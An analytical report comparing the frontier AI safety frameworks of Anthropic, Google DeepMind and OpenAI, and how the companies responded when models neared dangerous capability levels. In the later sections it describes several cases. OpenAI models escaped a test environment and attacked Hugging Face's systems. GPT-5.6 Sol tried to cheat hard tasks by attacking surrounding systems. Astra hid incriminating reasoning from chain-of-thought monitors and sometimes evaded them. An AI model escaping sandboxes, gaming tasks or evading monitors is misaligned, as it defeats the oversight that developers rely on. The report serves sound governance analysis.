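The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI define dangerous capabilities much more precisely than the responses to them. Their most detailed promises cover safeguards that the companies had already built or expected to need soon. For more dangerous models, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly promise to work out later what is needed, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has set a standard.

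### Anthropic's move from lists to arguments

Anthropic's 2023 policy began with a fixed list of controls for each AI Safety Level (ASL) and set out how the company would test for the next level. The company had to repeat its full tests after three months of improvements to a model, devote 1 percent of computing power to drawing out hidden abilities, and keep a sixfold margin of scale below the danger point. Someone with access to the company's records could have audited most of these requirements.

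In October 2024, Anthropic loosened nearly all of these rules. It doubled the interval between full assessments to six months. Instead of running tests named in advance, it now had to show, using whatever tests it thought best, that a model was still far enough from a threshold. It also rewrote the ASL-3 controls to describe what they had to achieve. The company said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and that nobody could yet calculate a precise safety margin. Both reasons are credible, but outsiders could no longer look up which result would count as a failure.

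Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. The 2024 version replaced this automatic response with a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it had described, did not call for ASL-3. Like the World Health Organization's pandemic phases, the checkpoint mostly serves to inform. It also requires little of the company, which therefore has little reason to deny that a model has reached it.

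The fullest advance description of ASL-3 was not part of the policy. In a plan that it labeled non-binding, Anthropic described four layers of protection against misuse in October 2024:

- control over who can use the model and for what
- programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers as they appear
- slower analysis of conversations for signs of danger
- quick repairs when someone finds a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards

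The company listed 17 groups of measures to protect model weights from theft, including planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Most bank and fishery rules are less detailed, but they are binding.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. That promise had guaranteed that the next trigger would be written down before it was needed. The company argued that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, it narrowed ASL-3 security to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders and by any insider working for a state. It reasoned that only a few employees could steal a model, whereas the main weapons danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards.

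Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3, released in February 2026. It stopped defining ASLs for future models because it had found lists of controls "overly rigid". It also stopped promising to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do, mainly because it feared that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace of development.

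By July, four smaller revisions had followed, for a total of nine versions in less than three years. Google published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were slow to change, so policymakers could not rewrite them when they became inconvenient. Anthropic's board must approve a change, but the company can publish it on the day it takes effect.

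### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

The July 2026 policy contains four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and a recommendation for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
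| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more topics; advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security around RAND's SL4 |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
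| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research; log all critical AI development; test alignment; improve attacks on its own safeguards; obtain outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves, probably with SL4 security |

The plan for known weapons comes closest to specifying a response. Its protections must include classifiers at least as robust as the first set Anthropic used. A tester with access could compare the two sets by attacking both. The company may change the details as long as the protection does not get weaker.

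Anthropic's plan first falls short of its recommendation at the level for new weapons. The company thinks that safety at this level would probably require much stronger security, but it promises only to extend existing protections to more topics. It does not explain what would make an argument "strong". It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and would prefer a third party to judge.

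Some plans for automated research are more concrete. For example, Anthropic wants its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report them. The roadmap that sets out such goals is not a hard commitment, so the company can change them, although it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it has missed it.

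Anthropic's firmest duties concern publication. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, say whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold, and explain whether it is following its own recommendations for the industry. An outsider can check whether Anthropic has met these duties as easily as whether a weak bank has met the 45-day deadline for its restoration plan. But the bank must show in its plan how it will increase its capital, while Anthropic may conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is substantial and that the benefits justify accepting it.

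### When Anthropic would delay development

The policy's remaining commitments to delay are in an appendix. They apply only to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match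 it but will not necessarily delay.

If Anthropic crosses the threshold while a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind, neither of its commitments to delay applies, because it does not have a secure lead and its competitors do not all have strong protections. This may well be the most likely situation in a close race. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix does not cover, but this is a statement of intent that nobody could show it had broken.

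A model that helps experts create new biological weapons does not trigger these commitments either, unless it can also automate AI research. Anthropic could still withhold the model and would have to report on the risk.

### Google's graded responses

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current basis for Google DeepMind's levels, has more stages below its most dangerous thresholds. Its main triggers are the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which concern severe harm. The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to catch models that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

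When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google studies it more closely and draws up a response plan. The plan usually centers on safeguards, but if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may include changing the alert threshold. This option can be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also allows Google to respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it.

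Google's two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) cover less severe harm than its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). One TCL concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Google develops safeguards and assesses the remaining risk at both TCLs and CCLs, but a CCL also requires a safety case. On paper, this makes the process proportional, because more severe potential harm requires more evidence of safety.

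Google also recommends a security level for each CCL, based on RAND's scale. It added Level 2+, which combines RAND's SL2 with measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to guard against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

| CCL | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons that adds severe expected harm | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
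| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defenses and adaptation by society make the cost of higher security hard to justify |
| Systematic manipulation in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | 3 | Theft could have lasting effects, but the weights are less useful without the systems around them |
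| Full automation of any Google team that works on AI capabilities | 4 | Theft could be catastrophic, which justifies even substantial costs |

Google is unusually open about costs, arguing that protection against cyber theft beyond level 2+ would probably not be worth the "costs to innovation". Stopping at that level should make the steps more manageable for the company and so more likely to happen. But Google would bear those costs itself, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a stolen model, so the company has a reason to overestimate the costs and underestimate the harm.

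Google's security levels are also only recommendations. The company may accept weaker security if it judges existing measures adequate or thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. For level 4, it stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt the standard. It may also choose specific safeguards against misuse after a model reaches a threshold. Karnofsky found the same feature in the company's first framework.

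Google never explicitly promises to halt development. It requires misuse safeguards only for releases outside the company. For misalignment and automated research, it also requires safeguards for risky internal uses, such as using a model to build security systems. Further development depends only on security, which the company can judge adequate even if it is below the recommended level.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

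OpenAI used to grade risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed Low and Medium because they had played no practical part in the company's decisions. The committee that reviewed the 2009 influenza pandemic similarly complained that the World Health Organization had more pandemic phases than distinct responses. Removing Low and Medium therefore made little practical difference, but OpenAI added nothing between High and Critical.

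OpenAI's requirements at the High level depend on the danger. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cyberattacks, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For AI self-improvement, it lists only security controls.

OpenAI follows a fixed procedure to choose the safeguards. Staff identify the ways a model could cause severe harm, select a safeguard for each, and decide how to measure its effectiveness and what result is good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the evidence. The framework gives examples of safeguards, but OpenAI warns that they are not a definitive checklist. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework generally does not state how much assurance the safeguards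 must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair for people outside the company, because they would know that a High model needed safeguards but not what those safeguards had to achieve.

At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A halt is an all-or-nothing response and, on its face, the most drastic commitment in the three frameworks. How much it restricts OpenAI depends on when the company writes the standard. If OpenAI writes it before a model reaches Critical, no halt is required, although the model must still have adequate safeguards during development. If a model reaches Critical first, OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard and meeting it. The text sets no minimum length or content for the standard, and does not make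 clear whether development of other models must stop too.

OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models became Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised a revision after finding that a new model might already be at that level. The company had released its first Critical model by late September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out. That paper proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for these practices.

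### Other developers and the European code

METR's December 2025 survey of twelve companies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists among the common elements a commitment to stop developing a model if worrying capabilities emerge before the company can put suitable safeguards in place. The survey includes Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Naver, Magic and G42 as well as the three larger developers. It predates Anthropic's rewrite by two months, so it does not reflect the conditions that Anthropic now attaches to a delay.

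The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to define a tier of risk above their model's current one, so they should always have another written trigger. The response can remain general. In wording that METR (2025) derived from the code, a framework must contain "a high-level description" of the company's current and planned measures.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European code and California law, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, the upper two tiers closely match the High and Critical levels, and the lowest covers models that add little to what people can already find or do. To meet the legal rules, OpenAI has therefore brought back a level much like those it had dropped as unused.

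The tiers OpenAI wrote for regulators do not have separate responses. OpenAI says it will tailor its safeguards to the model and will not deploy one whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The tiers also cover smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) still describes that framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so OpenAI's promise there to halt at Critical is separate from the tiers.

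### The same danger under three rules

All three companies worry about AI that speeds up AI research, because it could quickly lead to models with every other dangerous ability, but they set quite different thresholds for responding to it.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on speed | AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
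| Trigger based on replacing people | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Replaces any team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost | Works as a superhuman research scientist |
| Main response | The company's own plan; delay in some competitive situations | Level 3 security for acceleration, level 4 for automation, and a safety case for deployment | Halt until there is a Critical standard |

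In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which would fit two years' gains into one, an 81-fold gain. OpenAI's trigger would mean progress at five times the old rate. OpenAI does not use Anthropic's measure, but on the same scale the gain in three months would be about 1.7-fold at the old rate, 3-fold at Anthropic's threshold and 16-fold at OpenAI's.

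A developer whose progress had doubled would thus reach Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google's lower one. OpenAI would presumably treat the model as High, since that threshold requires only the equivalent of a good mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. It would then have to apply High security controls. OpenAI's framework adds no further requirement for self-improvement until the model reaches Critical, which requires a halt.

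Cost matters for the other triggers. An AI system that could do all of a company's research but cost four times as much as the staff would meet Anthropic's test, but probably not Google's.

People can disagree about whether even a numerical trigger has been met. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not be met if AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. For example, if the rate of progress would have fallen by half without AI, tools that doubled it would leave the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and admits that this has been hard to define.

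### Allowances for what rivals do

A safeguard costs a developer money and may achieve little if a similar model is available elsewhere without one. Each company accounts for this differently.

OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

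Google may consider rival models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If a public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little danger. It may also accept security that matches what others apply to similar models. Google does not attach OpenAI's conditions to these allowances.

Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on its competitors, but its own safeguards do not. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve any Risk Report in which the company relies heavily on competitors' weakness to justify going ahead. When Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, it must also describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation.

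These allowances are reasonable for each company alone, but if every developer may relax to just above the least careful one, a single careless release can lower standards throughout the industry. Banks must meet a fixed capital minimum, so a weak bank does not count as well capitalized just because its competitors are weaker. The developers' allowances are closer to Kasa and Spiegel's model, in which a regulator judges banks against the industry average and becomes lenient when they all do badly.

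### Who decides that a model has reached a level

None of the three frameworks requires consent from outside the company. Anthropic leaves the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, except where the board and the trust must also approve. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. Google refers only to the "appropriate governance function". A US bank regulator, by comparison, needs another agency's agreement to leave a critically undercapitalized bank open after 90 days.

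The nearest equivalent is an outside review. Anthropic must obtain one if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public Risk Report. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly complete version of the report. They publish their opinion but cannot block a release. The trust can also ask for a review at other times.

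OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That judgment could make the decision more or less cautious than the scores alone would. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out the possibility. This caution would be more reassuring if it were a rule. Google also acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

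### The three frameworks compared

| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response written down before the trigger? | Mostly for known weapons; future levels rely on plans and a "strong argument" | Security levels are named; other safeguards may be chosen later | Broad standards at High; a halt at Critical, with no standard yet for ending it |
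| What does it cost, and who pays? | The company pays; it avoids promising the most expensive measures alone | The company pays; it weighs security against "costs to innovation" | The company pays; the cost jumps if a model reaches Critical before a standard exists |
| Does the response grow with the danger? | Partly; two steps for weapons and one each for sabotage and automated research | Yes on paper, through alert thresholds, TCLs, CCLs and rising security | Two steps, with a possible halt at the upper one |
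| Is it automatic or a matter of judgment? | Judgment by executives; fixed deadlines for reports | Judgment by an internal body | Judgment by executives on a committee's advice; the halt is automatic once they decide that a model is Critical and no standard exists |
| When must development stop? | Only for a model that can automate AI research, and only in two competitive situations | No explicit promise to halt | At Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security |
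| Can rivals' conduct weaken the response? | Yes, for delays | Yes, for misuse safeguards and security | Yes, under stated conditions |

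## What have developers done when a model reached a level?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards when a model seemed close to a dangerous level, usually before they knew whether the model had reached that level. The safeguards have required computing power and engineering work, and have caused some delay. Neither company halted all development in response, and several times a company changed or reinterpreted a rule shortly before releasing a model the rule applied to.

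### Anthropic's first ASL-3 model

Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025. It had decided to do so a few months earlier, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need ASL-3 safeguards but thought its next top model might, so it chose to apply them to that model without waiting for proof that it needed them.

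Anthropic still had no proof that Opus 4 was above the threshold when it released the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 because the company could not rule out that the model was above the threshold, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. US bank regulators, by contrast, leave a bank in its category until its reported capital falls.

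Anthropic had also written down what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready:

- It would first try simpler measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the model's weights on an isolated network.
- If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from users or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing.
- It would pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

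Anthropic expected to need the harsher measures only rarely. It prepared early, so it could release Opus 4 with safeguards it judged sufficient.

The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers to block exchanges that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not design them to block single well-known facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It believed that building a weapon would take many exchanges over a long period, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which repeatedly get past a model's safeguards. It paid outsiders to find them and aimed to fix each one within days or weeks.

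To protect the weights from theft, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One requires a second person to approve an employee's access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. In a made-up example, if the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes can leave each hour, a thief would need 100 hours to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic described its actual limits as preliminary. It also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, compared with the 5 to 10 percent it had expected ASL-3 to require.

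### The running cost of the classifiers

Anthropic said that the classifiers needed "only moderate" extra computing power, but it did not give a figure for Opus 4. The best available figures come from a research version that it tested before the launch. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that version needed 23.7 percent more computing power than the model alone and refused an extra 0.38 percent of a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

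The amount of added computing then fell sharply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a detector that needs very little computing checks every exchange and a larger classifier serves as a second stage. The system added 3.5 percent as much computing as the last-generation system did, and refused 0.05 percent of real requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it is also harder to jailbreak.

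This is good evidence that a developer can afford a safeguard of this kind. It also shows a benefit of acting early that the banking and fishery examples lack, because Anthropic made its safeguard much cheaper within a year. A fishing fleet, by contrast, gives up roughly the same income each time its quota falls by a given amount. But the evidence covers only the classifiers, and Anthropic did not publish the cost of its security controls.

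### The security standard that changed first

On May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the company had to guard against most other employees. The new version also excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights.

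Anthropic called this a minor revision. For weapons, it considered jailbreaks a greater danger than theft by the few employees capable of it. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic argued that the main danger was the AI sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

The argument about weapons is reasonable, but the one about research is weaker, because a model that can do AI research would be valuable enough to competitors and governments to give them a reason to steal it. The change may also have reduced protection against outsiders. The standard still covered criminal hackers, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. A standard that does not require Anthropic to withstand a dishonest employee with access to the weights may not fully protect against a hacker using that employee's login.

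The timing is also a problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic already met the old standard when it changed it. If it did, it had little need to make the change that week. If it did not, it changed the standard just before complying would have become burdensome.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also objected that Anthropic said Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 without having publicly defined ASL-4, which it had originally promised to do by then. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had by then published thresholds for when it would need more than ASL-3, so it could compare the model with those, but it lacked a description of the safeguards that would follow.

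### Eleven months without filters for contractors

The ASL-3 safeguards had a large gap from the beginning. Anthropic hires contractors through other companies to talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological weapons classifiers did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping that would have revealed the problem.

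Many of the companies that hired the contractors could not have screened out even a low-skilled person who wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate safety tests. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It also thinks it has probably missed other problems of the same kind.

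The public learned about this in August 2026, 15 months after Anthropic announced the safeguards. The announcement was specific enough to check in principle, but only the company could see whether the classifiers were running everywhere they should have been. Bank regulators face a similar problem when a bank overstates the value of its loans, but they can send examiners to inspect the bank's records.

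### One model with two degrees of access

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, starting with organizations that defend critical software. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other topics, went to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that when Fable's cybersecurity classifiers detect a sensitive request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

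This is a finer-grained response than releasing or withholding a model. A Fable user with a cybersecurity question gets about the same help that was available before, while defenders with access to Mythos get the full ability. Anthropic also gives up less revenue than it would by holding the model back. It found the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. None of the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy concerns cyberattacks, so the policy did not trigger these safeguards.

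Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

Two weeks before the release, Anthropic had changed that threshold. The old wording covered a model that could "significantly help" such groups, The Next Web reports. The new wording covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said the revision would track the danger more closely, but by Anthropic's description, the model might well have met the old threshold.

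The change probably made less practical difference for Fable than it seems. Anthropic's plan for this level mainly extends its existing protections to more topics, and Fable's new classifiers already did this for biology and chemistry. Mythos came without some of these safeguards, so more depended on how well Anthropic chose its partners.

### Anthropic's decision in August 2026 not to pause

Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, 2026. It had developed Model 2, a model more capable than Mythos 5, and was using it heavily for programming and other internal work. The company had no plans to release Model 2 but did not slow development overall, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after several incidents in which AI models misbehaved during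 cybersecurity tests. It still held that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The policy supported this conclusion, because its commitments to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The company estimated that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, so the model had not crossed the threshold.

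That estimate is hard to check. Anthropic said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR had already criticized the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, which covered weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions, and that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. The review finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

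Anthropic was unusually open about these weaknesses. It had a Claude model compare a draft of the August report with internal records, and published the model's criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much the company had disclosed, including things that made it look bad. In April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power to request an external review, but it had not done so when the report came out.

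The company later changed its position and, by November 30, had paused the general release of new advanced models, a narrower step than pausing development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In April, the company had clarified that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require a pause.

### OpenAI's High level and a disputed promise

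OpenAI also prepared for its High level in advance. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it announced stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security controls, and began working with outside experts. In December 2025, it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

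This release led to an argument about what OpenAI had promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The group considered this a breach of California's Senate Bill 53, under which fines could reach millions of dollars.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model was both High in cybersecurity and able to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet both conditions. It agreed that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

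Critics disputed both parts of this defense. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked the necessary independence, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on tests of independence. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure independence and relied on indirect tests.

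OpenAI may always have read its framework the way it now describes. But because it gave the clarification when it released the model, the clarification cannot show what the company would have done if the stricter reading had been inconvenient earlier. The dispute also shows why vague promises are weak even when a law backs them. To fine OpenAI, California would have to establish that the company broke its framework, and OpenAI can answer that its critics have misread it. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

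### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's next model series was the clearest test so far of a promise to stop. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and work out how to exploit them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only the general goal.

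On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

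OpenAI was already tightening its controls by then, because other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face's systems. News reports often conflated the two events, and OpenAI sometimes gave both as reasons for slowing down. For most of the measures, it is possible to tell from OpenAI's posts which event prompted them.

| What OpenAI did | Main reason | How long it lasted |
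|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | OpenAI restored a limited form fairly quickly, then reviewed runs one by one |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Possible Critical capability | Much of it was still on hold on August 18 |
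| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, instead of only training and tests | Possible Critical capability | Still in place at release |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Safer training conditions for future versions of Astra; not clearly tied to one event | Until August 28 |
| Delayed parts of Astra's development and its release | Need to strengthen and test safeguards | Until September 3 for the release |

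The two-week training pause, which received the most attention, is therefore poor evidence that the Critical threshold worked. Better evidence comes from the additional monitoring, the delayed release and the pause on work that did not meet the security requirements.

### What the response to Astra cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. That percentage applies only to the monitored activity, not to Astra's total cost or the company's total computing bill. It is also an average for a system that covers other models, and the amount varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI already required this monitoring when its stronger models trained or took tests with tools. Because of the Critical finding, OpenAI extended it to everything else that Astra did with tools.

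The system's detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

This small rule is more specific than most of the Preparedness Framework. It sets a trigger, a response and a deadline. Stopping one run is also far less disruptive than stopping the development of a model. But a capable agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, and outsiders cannot see whether staff meet the deadline.

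The monitoring figure covers only part of the burden of security work. OpenAI said it had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The delay to Astra is hard to measure because the company had not announced a release date. It released the model 27 days after the first announcement, and some of that time would have gone into testing anyway. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so even a few weeks' delay could have mattered commercially.

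OpenAI's limits on Astra made the model less useful to some of its users. The company initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including long-running work unrelated to cybersecurity. It also acknowledged that the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

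### Confirmation and release

OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of the protective layer of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On a test of 20 recent, serious browser flaws, it found and used two that nobody had known about.

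In the same post, OpenAI declared the safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempted cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

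These results are encouraging, but Astra still complied with 8.5 percent of the jailbreak attempts, so its safety also depended on the other layers. OpenAI relied heavily on one of these, monitoring, for Astra, its most dangerous model, but that layer had become weaker. The monitors partly rely on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on September 3, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had seen this behavior mostly in tests that asked for it, and Astra broke fewer security rules overall than its predecessor.

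### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

Under the Preparedness Framework, a halt was supposed to last until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI's posts from August 7 to September 3 do not contain a standard that someone could apply to another model. In them, OpenAI describes its measures for Astra and concludes that they sufficiently reduce the risk. The company said it would revise the framework, but it released Astra before doing so.

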